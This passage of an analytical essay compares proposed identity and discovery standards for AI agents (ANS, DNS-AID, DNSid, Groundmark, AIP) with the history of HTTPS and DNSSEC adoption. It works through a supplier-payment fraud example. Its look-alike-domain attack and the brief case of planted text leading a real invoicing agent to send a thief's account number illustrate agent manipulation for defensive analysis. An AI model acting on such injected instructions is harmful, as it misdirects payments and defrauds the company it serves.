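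The mandatory parts of ANS don't prevent the attack that Courtney and colleagues use to introduce it, in which an attacker registers a look-alike domain, payments-supplier.example.com. The attacker controls that domain and so passes the ACME challenge. The attacker can also register an agent, sign the domain's records with DNSSEC and publish the right fingerprint. All three checks then succeed, and the payment agent verifies the attacker's agent at the Gold level.

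The table shows what a Gold check does with several mistakes, assuming that Brightwell has registered its agent and signs its DNS records.

| What goes wrong | Gold check | What could stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| A CA signs a false certificate for Brightwell's real domain | Fails | The check itself |
| The invoice comes from an agent on a look-alike domain | Passes | Comparing the domain with the supplier record |
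| The payment agent picks Brightwell Logistics | Passes | A payment token tied to the approved invoice |
| Planted text makes Brightwell's real agent give out a thief's account number | Passes | The account number in the supplier record |
| The company has already paid the invoice | Passes | A single-use payment token |

A small printer such as Brightwell may not run its own agent. If an accounting service runs one for Brightwell on the service's domain, the payment agent authenticates the accounting service and has to rely on the service's claim that Brightwell is a client and that the invoice is Brightwell's. Under the draft, the registration can identify the service as the provider and include Brightwell's legal identifier, and Brightwell can sign a statement authorising the service to register on its behalf. Both steps are optional, and small firms that outsource their invoicing are probably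 the least likely to take them.

### Legal identifiers and trust scores

One of the designers' two proposed defences against the look-alike domain is to add a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a worldwide company code that many small firms lack, to the agent's registration. Courtney and colleagues argue that such an identifier links the owner of a domain to a particular organisation. It would also let a relying party recognise the same company across several domains. If the payment agent had Brightwell's LEI on file, and somebody had verified the LEI in the registration, the look-alike would fail the check.

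The current ANS specification, however, marks its LEI profile as "Postponed", according to *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an article from Le Fil IA, a French news service written by AI agents. The two profiles marked "Active" are did:web and did:key. A did:web identifier is built from a domain and a did:key identifier from a public key, so a thief can create both, and neither adds any evidence about which company is behind the agent.

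The other response is a trust score. ANS is meant to establish only who an agent is. Independent scoring services would combine its log with audit reports and compliance scans, which their issuers update yearly or quarterly, and with records of transactions and disputes, which change within seconds. Each service would publish its own scores, and clients could choose between them.

A reputation score would probably catch many crude attacks, because a newly registered look-alike has no history. But a patient thief could build a history by filling small orders honestly. Even if the thief gave away the goods, 100 orders worth $20 each would cost only $2,000, and a false invoice could then bring in $50,000. A scoring service could give larger past transactions more weight, but then small honest suppliers would look risky when they sent their first large invoice.

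A good score also doesn't show that the agent is paying the right firm. Brightwell Logistics may have an excellent record, but it did not send the invoice. Scores suit an agent looking for any reliable printer, but one that has to pay a particular printer needs an exact match with something its company already knows. A model that sees the score may even become less cautious, as the orchestrators that Mao and colleagues tested did when software attested their subagents' identities.

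### How finished the standard is

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, announced in June 2026 that it intended to take on ANS, and made it one of its projects on November 10. 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026), a summary of the announcement on a page sponsored by GoDaddy, describes a complete seven-document specification supported by eleven organisations. CircleID lists Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Salesforce among them.

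"Complete" overstates the status of the specifications, which the project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, calls drafts under active development. Le Fil IA gives their version numbers as 0.1.0 or 0.2.0. On November 16 a GoDaddy employee proposed changing their status to "Active", but the project had not accepted the change three days later. The code is further along than their draft status suggests. When the Cloud Security Alliance reviewed ANS in June, the cryptography in its reference implementation was only a stand-in for demonstrations. The current one includes a working registration authority, a log and a program that verifies registrations offline.

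The documents require less than the April draft did. According to Le Fil IA, the identity certificate and the DANE record are now optional, and a domain doesn't need DNSSEC. A fully compliant ANS agent can therefore offer its clients no way to reach Silver. A registration's cancellation can take up to 2 hours and 10 minutes to reach a client that verifies offline, while a bank transfer can take seconds. A company that learns of a stolen key should therefore also warn its customers directly.

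The current version also leaves out delegation, and according to the website, applications still control what another agent may do. *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* (Rudra, 2026) compares ANS to a website's domain name and certificate. The comparison also applies to the limits of ANS, since a customer can't learn whom to pay from a website's certificate.

### Finding an agent with DNS-AID and Verisign's records

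Two other designs focus on finding agents. In May, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched DNS-AID, a project for publishing and discovering agents through the DNS. Infoblox, which sells DNS products, originally developed it. A company publishes its agents under a reserved part of its domain. Brightwell might list its invoicing agent at invoices._agents.brightwell.test, with a record that gives the agent's address, the protocol it uses and pointers to more information. The design requires DNSSEC and uses DANE to tie the address to a certificate.

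Infoblox and GoDaddy describe DNS-AID and ANS as complementary. Courtney and colleagues propose that a client use DNS-AID to find an agent's address and ANS to decide whether to trust the agent. This division is reasonable, although DNS-AID already authenticates the agent's machine through DANE. The client must still know the right domain beforehand. Given brightwell.test, it can find which of Brightwell's agents handles invoices, but the records don't show whether brightwell.test belongs to the Brightwell it is looking for.

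Verisign, which runs the registries for .com and .net, wants to put everything needed to find and contact an agent into one new type of DNS record. *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (2026), a draft that four Verisign employees filed in June, calls this record AIDISCA. It holds an agent's protocol, capabilities, address and certificate data. The draft also defines a second type, AIINDEX, which lists the domain names where AIDISCA records can be found.

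A DNS answer that fits into one packet avoids extra round trips and some failures, so the usual target is at most 1,232 bytes. In *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026) estimated how much room an agent's record would need. They had too few real agents to measure, so they used 119,757 addresses of ordinary web services and the names of tools on Model Context Protocol servers.

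| Part of the answer | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Address (90% of those measured were no longer) | 108 |
| Capabilities (19 tool names of 26 characters) | 494 |
| Protocol | 7 |
| DNSSEC signature with a 2048-bit RSA key | 296 |
| Certificate fingerprint | 35 |
| DNS header, names and other fields | 86 |
| Total | 1,026 |

The total is 83% of the target. The estimate is conservative in some respects, because it excludes name compression and is based on large signatures. With the smaller elliptic-curve signatures that many domains now use, the total would be 834 bytes.

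It is less cautious about agents with many tools. The table leaves 206 bytes spare, so an answer could hold about 700 characters of tool names. Tool names needed more than 572 characters for 5% of servers and more than 1,918 for 1%, so between 1% and 5% of servers would have too many to fit. These percentages cover only the 13,607 servers, about a fifth of the total, whose code contained tool names that the researchers' software could detect.

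Post-quantum signatures would be a bigger problem. An ML-DSA-44 signature alone takes 2,420 bytes, nearly twice the target, and would bring the answer to about 3,190 bytes. The DNS can send long answers over a slower connection, and Seethiraju and colleagues cite failure rates of only 0.1% to 0.3% for oversized answers. Verisign's records would therefore still work but would lose much of their advantage.

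Seethiraju and colleagues contrast their single record with ANS and DNS-AID, which both need several lookups. They measured the sizes of all three but did not time them. They state that their comparison begins after a client has identified or selected an agent. It therefore does not cover choosing between Brightwell Printing and Brightwell Logistics.

### Naming a responsible owner with DNSid and Groundmark

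DNSid is closer to the WorkOS problem. It comes from Identity Digital, which says it operates more than 34 million domains. An agent's owner publishes one signed record under the agent's domain, identifying who is responsible for the agent. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German survey of these proposals, explains that the identity should remain traceable after the agent's key changes or the domain gets a new owner. Identity Digital advertises DNSid as a birth certificate for agents, and in September it spun the work out into a company called Known.

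A lasting record of this kind would help a company that wants to complain, investigate or sue after an agent has caused harm. Before a payment, it helps only if the payment agent has a reason to believe the record. A thief can publish a correctly signed record for their own domain and put almost anything in it, so somebody has to check the owner's details.

In Groundmark, a separate identity service confirms the details of an agent's operator and must disclose how it checked them. Elliot Noss, who used to run the domain company Tucows, and Mark Jeftovic have submitted two drafts for Groundmark to the IETF. An agent signs each request, and its public key is in a DNSSEC-signed record under its operator's domain, so no central registration authority is involved.

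Requiring disclosure is useful because it lets clients choose services by what they checked. With an ordinary certificate, a relying party has to read the CA's policies to learn what the CA did. A Groundmark client could in principle accept only services that had looked up a company's registration number, then compare that number with the one in the supplier record. The client would still depend on the service's honesty, and if it accepted many services, it would depend on the least honest one.

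### Identities that don't start from a domain

Not every agent has a domain. The NANDA index, from a project that began at MIT, keeps a small signed record for each agent. The record points to a longer description, which somebody else can host and which can include signed statements from third parties. The agent's operator can then change the description often without changing the index. A client has to decide whose statements to accept, as it does with ANS scores or Groundmark's identity services.

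The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) can work without an index because it allows self-certifying identifiers, which are built from an agent's public key, like the key-based names in Zooko's triangle. A company would therefore need a petname for each agent it deals with, and first contact has the same weakness as in SSH.

AIP also includes delegation, which the current version of ANS leaves out. A manager can sign a token that allows the payment agent to take certain actions, and the payment agent can sign a narrower one for a helper. Whoever receives the helper's request can follow the signatures back to the manager and check that no step added permissions. Most of the other designs offer less evidence of authorization. However, the token protects the $50,000 from a thief's invoice only if it specifies the account number as well as the amount.

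### Signed agent cards and signed requests

The A2A protocol, which Google introduced so that agents from different companies could work together, uses a file called an agent card to list an agent's skills, its address and how to log in to it. The publisher can sign the card, so a client can detect changes even if it gets the card from a directory or another source. If the client fetches both the card and the key from the publisher's website, the signature adds little to what HTTPS already provides. In either case, the signature proves who published the list of skills, but the list may still be false.

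Signed web requests work in the opposite direction, by letting a website check which company's bot is visiting. Any bot can claim to be a well-known one in the text it sends, so the site checks the signature against a key that the bot's operator has published. The IETF's steering group announced a working group on this, Web Bot Auth, in October 2025 (IESG, *WG Action*, 2025). The signature helps a shop decide whether to admit or block an agent, but it gives the agent no information about the shop, so an agent could correctly identify itself to a fake shop.

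### The designs and the four questions

The table shows what each design links and which of the four questions it helps answer. Resolution here means finding an agent's identifier or address, the only kind of resolution these designs are meant to provide.

| Design | What it links | Resolution | Authentication | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | A domain and a software version to certificates and a log entry | Yes | Yes | No |
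| DNS-AID | A domain and a capability to an address and a certificate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verisign's records | An agent's domain name to an address, capabilities and a certificate | Yes | Yes | No |
| DNSid | An agent's domain to a responsible owner | No | Yes | No |
| Groundmark | A signed request to a domain and an operator | No | Yes | No |
| NANDA index | An agent's name to a signed description | Yes | Partly | No |
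| AIP | An agent to a key, and a request to a chain of permissions | No | Yes | Partly |
| Signed A2A cards | An agent's description to its publisher's key | Partly | Partly | No |
| Signed bot requests | A web request to an operator's key | No | Yes, of the bot | No |

The table has no column for selection because it would be empty. Several designs help a client choose among agents by capability, but none determines which Brightwell an instruction refers to. That depends on the invoice, the supplier record and what the user meant, none of which is in a public directory.

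The table largely confirms that these systems help agents authenticate one another or prove who they are, but don't verify what an agent then acts on. A customer's account in a shop's database has no domain or published key, and neither does a file on a company's server or a flight reservation. An airline's agent could have valid credentials in all nine systems and still cancel the wrong Sophia Silva's flight. The designers aren't to blame, because an outside registry can't know which of a shop's customers is on the line, and for privacy reasons it shouldn't. The shop has to identify the customer in its own lookup tool, for instance with the street check.

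Bank accounts are a better test, because the account belongs to another organisation and an outside party, the bank, knows who holds it. Authenticating Brightwell's agent lets the payment agent get the account number from it instead of from an email that anyone could have forged, and defenders of these designs can reasonably call that a good source. Authentication doesn't ensure that the number is right, though. Brightwell's agent may have read the forged email too, and it would then send the thief's account number over a connection that passes every check.

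Binding the bank account directly to the company would be stronger. ANS lets an agent's public description include signed claims from third parties. The April draft's examples are a security audit and an inventory of the agent's software. Brightwell's bank could sign a claim that an account belongs to the company that controls brightwell.test. The payment program would then check the bank's signature and compare the account number with the one on the invoice. A hijacked invoicing agent could not forge the bank's claim. The draft does not define this kind of claim, and it leaves the standard claim types and the approval of issuers to future work. Banks would also have to be willing to issue these claims, and many already offer a simpler check of the payee's name.

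### Who sells the names

Many of the people behind these proposals work for companies that would profit from them. The April draft's lead author works at GoDaddy, which sells domains and certificates, and ANS requires every agent to have a domain. DigiCert, a supporter, sells certificates. Verisign and Identity Digital earn fees on the domains they manage. *Birth certificates for AI agents* (2026), from the trade publication Domain Name Wire, suggests that agent identity could help the domain business grow.

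These interests are a reason to examine the designs' assumptions, though they don't make the designs wrong. An engineer with no commercial interest might also start with the DNS, because almost every company already has a domain and the DNS has answered lookups on a huge scale for four decades. But domain companies are inclined to treat control of a domain as the identity that matters, and a registrar collects a fee for the look-alike domain as well as for the genuine one. These companies earn nothing from the check that would protect the payment, a comparison with the paying company's own supplier record.

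### The DAWN session and its working group

The IETF considered several of these proposals on July 21, 2026, at a meeting in Vienna on the Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN), held to decide whether to form a working group. Before the meeting, *Gap Analysis and Applicability Statement for Discovery Protocols* (Moussa and Akhavain, 2026) compared DAWN's requirements with existing ways of discovering agents and proposed combining some of them.

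According to the IETF minutes (2026), the sharpest disagreement was over scale. Some participants wanted an agent to be able to search the whole internet for a French-to-English translator. Eric Rescorla called discovery at that scale implausible and thought it "comically premature" to discuss whether to use the DNS. Jonathan Rosenberg wanted to exclude internet-wide discovery as unsolvable. Jari Arkko proposed a single realistic problem, discovering an agent that belongs to a party the client already knows and trusts.

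The other dispute was over trust, which the plan left out. Muhammad Usama Sardar objected that this made little sense if some discovered agents might be malicious. Naveed Ihsanullah, who wrote the DNSid draft, asked the group to specify which identity and accountability properties it depended on before starting work on a protocol. Steven Mih spoke for developers whose agents have no domain name and asked that they not be treated as second-class. Ramesh Raskar, who leads NANDA, suggested a hybrid, since different parties may maintain an agent's identity, its description and the machine it runs on. Éric Vyncke, the IETF official responsible for the session, insisted on a narrow scope and ended the session unsure whether a group would be formed.

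The IETF charter *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), approved on October 22, gives its working group a mostly narrow scope. The group will define how a client discovers agents on a local network, within an organisation, or at another organisation with which it has a trust relationship. The charter excludes searching the wider internet, managing agents' identities, evaluating trust, and choosing an agent according to what a user intends. It does require the group to protect the integrity of the information that clients and directories exchange.

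These limits make the task achievable, and an established supplier fits Arkko's description of a known and trusted party. Once the payment agent has Brightwell's domain, a DAWN protocol could lead it to the invoicing agent. The charter allows a later group to work on identity and trust, but until one does, ANS, DNSid and Groundmark have no common standard to converge on. A company whose suppliers choose different systems will have to support several of them or keep checking domains and account numbers against its own records, which it needs to do anyway.

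## Why some internet security mechanisms were adopted and others were not

A naming system for agents protects a payment only if both Brightwell and its customer use it. Internet engineers have faced this problem many times. Most web browsing now uses HTTPS, but that took more than twenty years. Most domains still lack DNSSEC signatures 16 years after operators signed the DNS root. Adoption depended more on who paid, who benefited, and whether anyone could refuse to deal with non-adopters than on technical quality, which explains little of the difference.

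### What makes a protocol spread

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) looked for patterns in eight case studies. What mattered most at the start was that the protocol met a real need and that early adopters benefited even though the rest of the internet didn't support it yet. It also helped if the people who had to do the work were the ones who benefited. Good design had little effect on whether a protocol caught on, and security flaws seldom prevented adoption, because attackers take an interest only once a protocol is popular.

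WEP, the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, spread widely even though it misused its cipher, because each network's owner could switch it on alone and there was no alternative. SSH beat rivals that needed key servers or certificates, which other people would have had to provide without benefiting themselves. Multicast between networks did not spread widely. It saves bandwidth by sending one copy of a video stream and letting routers duplicate it. But every router on the path has to support it, and most of the benefit goes to the applications.

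Thaler and Aboba drew their list of factors from the same cases they used to illustrate it, so it probably explains those cases better than it predicts new ones. They also advise waiting five to ten years before calling a protocol a failure. By that standard, nobody can call ANS, first proposed in 2025, a failure before about 2030.

### A threshold, worked through with 1,000 sites

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models the case where a protocol's value to each user depends on how many others have adopted it. Suppose 1,000 websites could adopt a protocol, and each adopter's yearly benefit is $100 multiplied by the share of sites that have adopted it. A site adopts the protocol when the benefit exceeds the cost, and drops it when it doesn't.

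| Share of sites that have adopted | Benefit to each adopter | Net gain if adopting costs $30 | Net gain if adopting costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | −$29 | −$4 |
| 10% | $10 | −$20 | $5 |
| 30% | $30 | $0 | $25 |
| 50% | $50 | $20 | $45 |
| 100% | $100 | $70 | $95 |

When adoption costs a site $30, the threshold is 30%. Below it, no site chooses to adopt, although each would be $70 better off if they all did. Suppose someone orders 100 of the 1,000 sites to adopt. Adoption reaches 10% and stops. If the cost then falls to $5, the threshold drops to 5%, and those 100 sites are enough to make adoption worthwhile for the other 900.

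The straight line is a simplification. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve on which the first adopters add more value than later ones:

B(x) = ln(1 + (e^M − 1) × x)

Here x is the share of adopters and M is the benefit when everyone has adopted. If one unit is worth $20, then M is 5 and a cost of $30 is 1.5 units. The threshold becomes (e^1.5 − 1) / (e^5 − 1), or about 2.4% instead of 30%. The model can therefore explain why a protocol stalls, but we can't use it to predict the percentage at which a real one will take off unless we know the shape of its benefit curve.

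Authentication has an extra difficulty. When an unsigned message arrives, the recipient can't tell whether it is a forgery or comes from an honest sender who hasn't adopted signatures. Accepting it throws away most of the benefit of checking, and rejecting it cuts off everyone who hasn't adopted. Suppose that losing contact with all the other sites would cost $50 a year, and losing contact with some of them proportionately less. Checking strictly is then worthwhile only if

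100x > 30 + 50 × (1 − x)

which raises the threshold from 30% to about 53%. The extra cost disappears if the recipient has a trustworthy way to learn who always signs, because it can then reject unsigned messages from those senders only. Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC would provide this, by letting a domain publish a signed statement that it uses authentication.

They also list ways to get a protocol past the adoption threshold: requiring everyone or some users to adopt it, subsidising it, agreeing to adopt it together, starting within one large organisation, and bundling it with something people already want. HTTPS eventually benefited from several of these at once.

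### HTTPS before and after Let's Encrypt

According to Ozment and Schechter, a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000 in 2006. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, so shops and banks had it, but adoption had stalled. There were fewer than 300,000 server certificates, while .com alone had 40 million domains.

HTTPS took effort to set up as well as money. In *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues watched 28 knowledgeable people set it up, interviewed seven security auditors, and concluded that the process was far too complex even for skilled people.

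Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automated much of the work. Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust paid to start it. IdenTrust, an established certificate authority, also vouched for its certificates, so existing browsers accepted them from the start. ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that it issued its first certificate in September 2015 and its millionth the following March. By September 2025 it was issuing ten million on some days.

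Few of those certificates required a decision by the site's owner. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* points out that individuals and small businesses mostly rely on hosting providers to run their sites, so one provider can switch on HTTPS for thousands of customers. Let's Encrypt reached a million certificates a day in 2018 partly because Squarespace and Shopify had built it into their services.

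According to ISRG, the encrypted share of page loads rose from below 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years, and it has been close to 95% in the US for some time. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives the starting figure as 39%, perhaps counting from a later date. Aas rightly doesn't claim all the credit for Let's Encrypt, because browser makers were also pushing for HTTPS at the time. They limited the faster HTTP/2 protocol and features such as location to secure sites, so site owners who wanted these needed HTTPS. In 2017 Chrome began to label HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers "Not secure", and in 2018 it extended the label to all HTTP pages. These changes overlapped, so we can't say how much each contributed.

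Browser makers could not have started with the warnings. In her talk *Inside "MOAR TLS"* (Schechter, 2017), Google's Emily Schechter discussed why even the label had taken years. If 30% of page loads are encrypted, someone who loads 100 pages a day would see a warning on every unencrypted page, or 70 times a day, and people would soon stop reading it. According to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*, HTTPS accounted for 95% to 99% of Chrome page visits by 2020, with little growth since.

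A stronger warning became practical only after free certificates had raised HTTPS adoption, because it would then interrupt users less often. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gave site owners a year's notice that Chrome would ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced in October that this now applied to everyone. Chrome doesn't ask again about a site the user has approved, and Google expects most people to see the question rarely (Oberoi, 2026, *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*).

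HTTPS also breaks often. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019) counted millions of hosts with faulty or insecure settings, some of which set off browser warnings. But visitors see the warning and complain, and the site's owner can usually fix the fault the same day. Browser makers can also now set much shorter deadlines. When Google announced in December 2026 that Chrome would stop trusting CA keys on the P-256 curve, it gave just over three months' notice. After that, visitors to the affected sites will see a full-page warning.

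### DNSSEC since 2010

Operators signed the DNS root with DNSSEC in July 2010 and .com in March 2011. According to measurements from around 2024, roughly a third of internet users relied on resolvers that check DNSSEC signatures, but only about one in twenty .com domains was signed.

DNSSEC requires work from some people and protects others. A domain's owner has to manage keys and keep the parent zone's records up to date, but this protects only visitors whose resolvers check signatures. A resolver operator who checks them protects users only when they visit signed domains. Ozment and Schechter described most of this in 2006. They cited an estimate that full deployment would double or triple the bandwidth a registry needed, and an expert who saw "no obvious immediate benefits" for registries. Companies that sold domains would add support only if customers asked for it, and few did. HTTPS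 also spread in the meantime, and because it already protects visitors against most forged addresses, DNSSEC had less to add.

Checking DNSSEC signatures spread further than signing domains because fewer companies had to decide to do it. Comcast, a large US internet provider, turned on checking for its customers in 2012, and Google did so for its public resolver in 2013. Signing spread where somebody paid for it. The registries for .nl and .se gave resellers a discount on signed domains, hosting companies then signed their customers' domains in bulk, and more than half of .nl and .se domains are now signed. The US government ordered its agencies to sign their .gov domains in 2008, but this did little to increase signing in .com.

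A domain owner's mistake in signing its DNS records could hurt the internet providers that checked the signatures. NASA made such a mistake in January 2012, and Comcast's resolvers correctly refused to return an address for nasa.gov. Customers of providers that didn't check signatures could still open the site, so some of Comcast's customers accused it of blocking NASA. Operators of resolvers that check signatures now often switch off the check for a domain they believe is broken by accident.

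Slack, the workplace chat service, tried to adopt DNSSEC in September 2021, but ran into a problem and withdrew its signatures. Resolvers had stored a record showing that its domain was signed, so they rejected the unsigned answers. Fewer than 1% of Slack's users lost access, some of them for a day. A site owner who hears such stories may reasonably decide that DNSSEC is more likely to take the site offline than to stop an attack.

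### DANE in mail and in browsers

DANE, which publishes a server's certificate fingerprint in signed DNS records, came to be used in email because it solved the problem of unsigned messages that Ozment and Schechter described. A receiving mail server may offer encryption, but an attacker on the network path can delete the offer. The sender then usually delivers the message unencrypted, because some servers really don't offer encryption. A DANE record proves that the receiving server supports encryption and shows which certificate or key to expect. The sender can then refuse to send unencrypted mail to that server and still deliver to servers without DANE records.

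The IETF published the standard for using DANE with mail servers in 2015. It lets a domain identify its mail server's certificate in a DNS record protected by DNSSEC. By around 2024, about four million domains had these records for their mail, or roughly 1% of all registered domains, largely because hosting companies had set them up for all their customers. Microsoft added DANE to its hosted mail service between 2022 and 2024. Gmail relies on MTA-STS instead, a rival standard that doesn't need DNSSEC. The usual mistake with DANE is to renew a certificate and forget to update the record. Sending servers that check the record then hold the mail and retry for several days, so the administrator often has time to fix the record before any mail is lost.

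No major browser checks DANE. The address already indicates that a site should use HTTPS, and CAs already vouch for the site's key, so DANE would mainly add protection against false certificates. Checking it would require an extra lookup, and some home routers and office networks drop the DNS data it needs. If a browser refused to open pages on those networks, it would lose users, but if it opened them anyway, an attacker could avoid the check by blocking the data.

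| Mechanism | Who paid | Who gained | Who could compel | What a mistake did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Site owners, then also Let's Encrypt's sponsors | Sites and their visitors | Card companies, then browser makers | Visitors saw a warning, and the owner could fix the fault |
| DNSSEC | Domain owners, registries and resolver operators | Visitors whose resolvers check | Governments and some registries, within their own domains | The site vanished for some people, who blamed their provider |
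| DANE in mail | Mail hosts | People who exchange mail with those hosts | Large mail providers, for the mail they handle | Mail waited in a queue |
| DANE in browsers | Browser makers and users would have | Sites at risk from false certificates | Browser makers, who chose not to | Pages would have failed on some networks |

### Platforms and governments that can refuse agents

This history suggests that agent identity will spread first where a few platforms can turn away agents that lack it. The prediction would be wrong if, by 2029, most companies' agents carried verifiable identities even though the largest shops, banks and software platforms still served anonymous agents just as readily.

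There are early signs that platforms want the power to refuse unidentified agents. In October 2025 Visa, which had once required merchants to use HTTPS, published a protocol that helps merchants recognise shopping agents. A month later Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent posed as a person using Chrome. Neither step amounts to refusing all unidentified agents.

Governments can also refuse agents on their own networks. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for "a common identity system" that covers agents. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), he said the government had no unified system across its agencies and planned to start testing tools that autumn. The .gov order of 2008 suggests that such a system could spread through the government but not beyond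 it.

The US standards institute NIST has moved more slowly and can't compel private companies. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a demonstration project built on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. In the paper, NIST asks basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to tie it to a responsible human. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses, and in November the project was still being planned. NIST also began a blog series on the subject, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

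The project will at first cover only agents that companies run themselves, and leave out "external agents from untrusted sources". It could therefore help a company manage its own payment agent but not help that agent identify Brightwell's, which is a harder problem that the project may never address. Starting with a company's own agents is sensible, since SSH also spread inside organisations that controlled both ends of the connection.

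Refusing unverified agents also works better for a bank granting access than for a company paying its suppliers. The bank loses little by turning away an agent without credentials, because the agent's owner wants access and will get credentials. But if a company has 500 suppliers and only ten have registered agents, a payment agent that refuses the rest can't pay 98% of the suppliers. The company could instead note in its supplier record which ten always use a verified agent, and require one only from them. This serves the same purpose as Ozment and Schechter's signed statement, and the company can do it without waiting for anyone else.

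### Free and automatic credentials

Agent identity is also unlikely to spread beyond large companies unless credentials are free and software can issue and renew them. This prediction would be wrong if people adopted millions of credentials that cost money and took manual work, even though no platform required them.

In 2026, secure ways of identifying agents compete with shared passwords. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* described people giving agents their login details, and developers giving them long-lived keys because that is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it. For consumers, NIST concludes that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path". The OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, similarly warns in *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* that teams will cut corners if the requirements are too burdensome.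 Both statements are expert judgement, not measurement, but they agree with what happened on the web.

ANS meets part of the condition because it automates its domain check, as Let's Encrypt does, but owners and customers must still do some setup. Being free isn't enough for adoption either, since free software for signing domains has been available for as long as DNSSEC has, and most owners never used it.

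### Checks that stop too many tasks

Operators will probably switch off identity checks that often block legitimate work, as resolver operators did for domains with broken signatures. This prediction would be wrong if a widely used agent product's identity check blocked many legitimate tasks for a year and nearly all customers left it on.

Shorter certificate lifetimes will cause more false alarms if companies don't automate carefully. In the April draft of ANS, the DANE record contains a fingerprint of the whole certificate, so every renewal needs a new record. Suppose 500 suppliers each forget to update the record at one renewal in 100. With certificates that last 200 days, there are about 910 renewals and nine false alarms a year. With 47-day certificates, there are about 3,900 renewals and 39 false alarms. If one real attack a year also triggers an alarm, one alarm in ten is real with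 200-day certificates and one in 40 with 47-day certificates. Companies could avoid most of these false alarms by publishing a fingerprint of the key instead and keeping the same key when the certificate changes.

There is less evidence from 2026 on this point. NIST compares agents that ask for approval too often with attackers who send login prompts until a tired victim accepts one, and warns that people will click "allow" to keep the work moving. Several of the browser agents tested in 2025 had lost their phishing warnings, apparently by accident and not because of false alarms.

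### Rival standards

Competing standards can hold back adoption even when many companies want to adopt one. In the example with 1,000 sites, suppose 40% adopt a standard but split evenly among four that don't work together. Each standard then has 10% of the sites, well below the 30% threshold, so the adopters lose money even though 40% would have been enough for a single standard. It is rational for companies to wait until one standard wins, but their waiting delays that.

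The number of candidates for a common agent identity standard was still growing in 2026. Seethiraju and colleagues list AGNTCY and AgentDNS in addition to the better-known designs. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that the chip maker added its own controls in September. The predicted delay in adopting a common standard will not have happened if, by the end of 2028, most agents that work across companies use one standard while all these rivals are still available.

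The designs may interfere with each other less than four incompatible networks would, because several do different jobs and most rely on domains. Mail servers can support both DANE and MTA-STS, though each must be maintained separately. Thaler and Aboba found that when proposals were similar, the one with open code and specifications often won. That gives an open design such as ANS an advantage over a proprietary one, but doesn't help choose between open designs.

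GoDaddy's chief strategy officer argues for a single open standard in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026), warning that without one, each company's agents will work best with its preferred merchants and payment providers. GoDaddy has a commercial interest in ANS, and the article oversells it as a way to confirm what an agent is authorized to do, which the current version doesn't cover. The warning about closed systems is still reasonable. Seethiraju and colleagues observe that agents can already find others on their own platform by name, but have no built-in way to find those on a rival's.

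### Why agents might move faster

The web may be a poor guide to how agents will adopt security mechanisms. Browser makers tried for years to teach people to read addresses and company names, with little success, whereas a company can add a check to all its agents in one update. A few companies also supply most of the models that agents use. In the threshold example, a supplier that controls 40% of the agents can pass the 30% mark alone. Agents could also make adoption easier, because they may be able to do the complicated configuration that skilled people failed to get right in the study by Krombholz and colleagues.

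This argument is strong for checks that need only one side to change. A supplier of agents could make its software reject revoked certificates, require proof of logging and refuse to turn validation off, without Brightwell having to do anything. These are also the easiest improvements to make, so it would be disappointing if their adoption took as long as that of HTTPS.

Control over the software is less effective when the other side has to act. Updating the payment agent doesn't create a registration for Brightwell, get its bank to sign a claim about its account or repair its DNS records. Google controlled Chrome completely but still waited until most sites had HTTPS before it warned people about sites without it. The company that supplies a model may not control the software around it, and anyone can run an open-weight model with the checks removed.

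### What central control and shared identifiers would cost

This kind of speed requires a few companies to have a great deal of control. Even the success of HTTPS left certificate issuance concentrated. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) found that 60.7% of websites used Let's Encrypt in January, giving it a 64.1% share of the CA market. In March 2020, Let's Encrypt found that a bug had affected about three million of its certificates, which the rules required it to revoke within days. It left more than a million in place past the deadline because revoking them would have broken too many sites. That was probably the right decision, but a small CA would have had a much weaker case for delay, since revoking its certificates would have broken fewer sites.

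Let's Encrypt is at least a nonprofit with no products to favour, and a website can use the same software to get a free certificate elsewhere. An AI company that decided which suppliers its agents accept might profit from treating a competitor's agents as unverified. It could also block many payments by mistake. If its agents made a million payments a day and an update wrongly rejected 1%, 10,000 would be blocked on the first day. Domain-based identities reduce these dangers somewhat, since Brightwell could take its domain and its record of past dealings to another platform.

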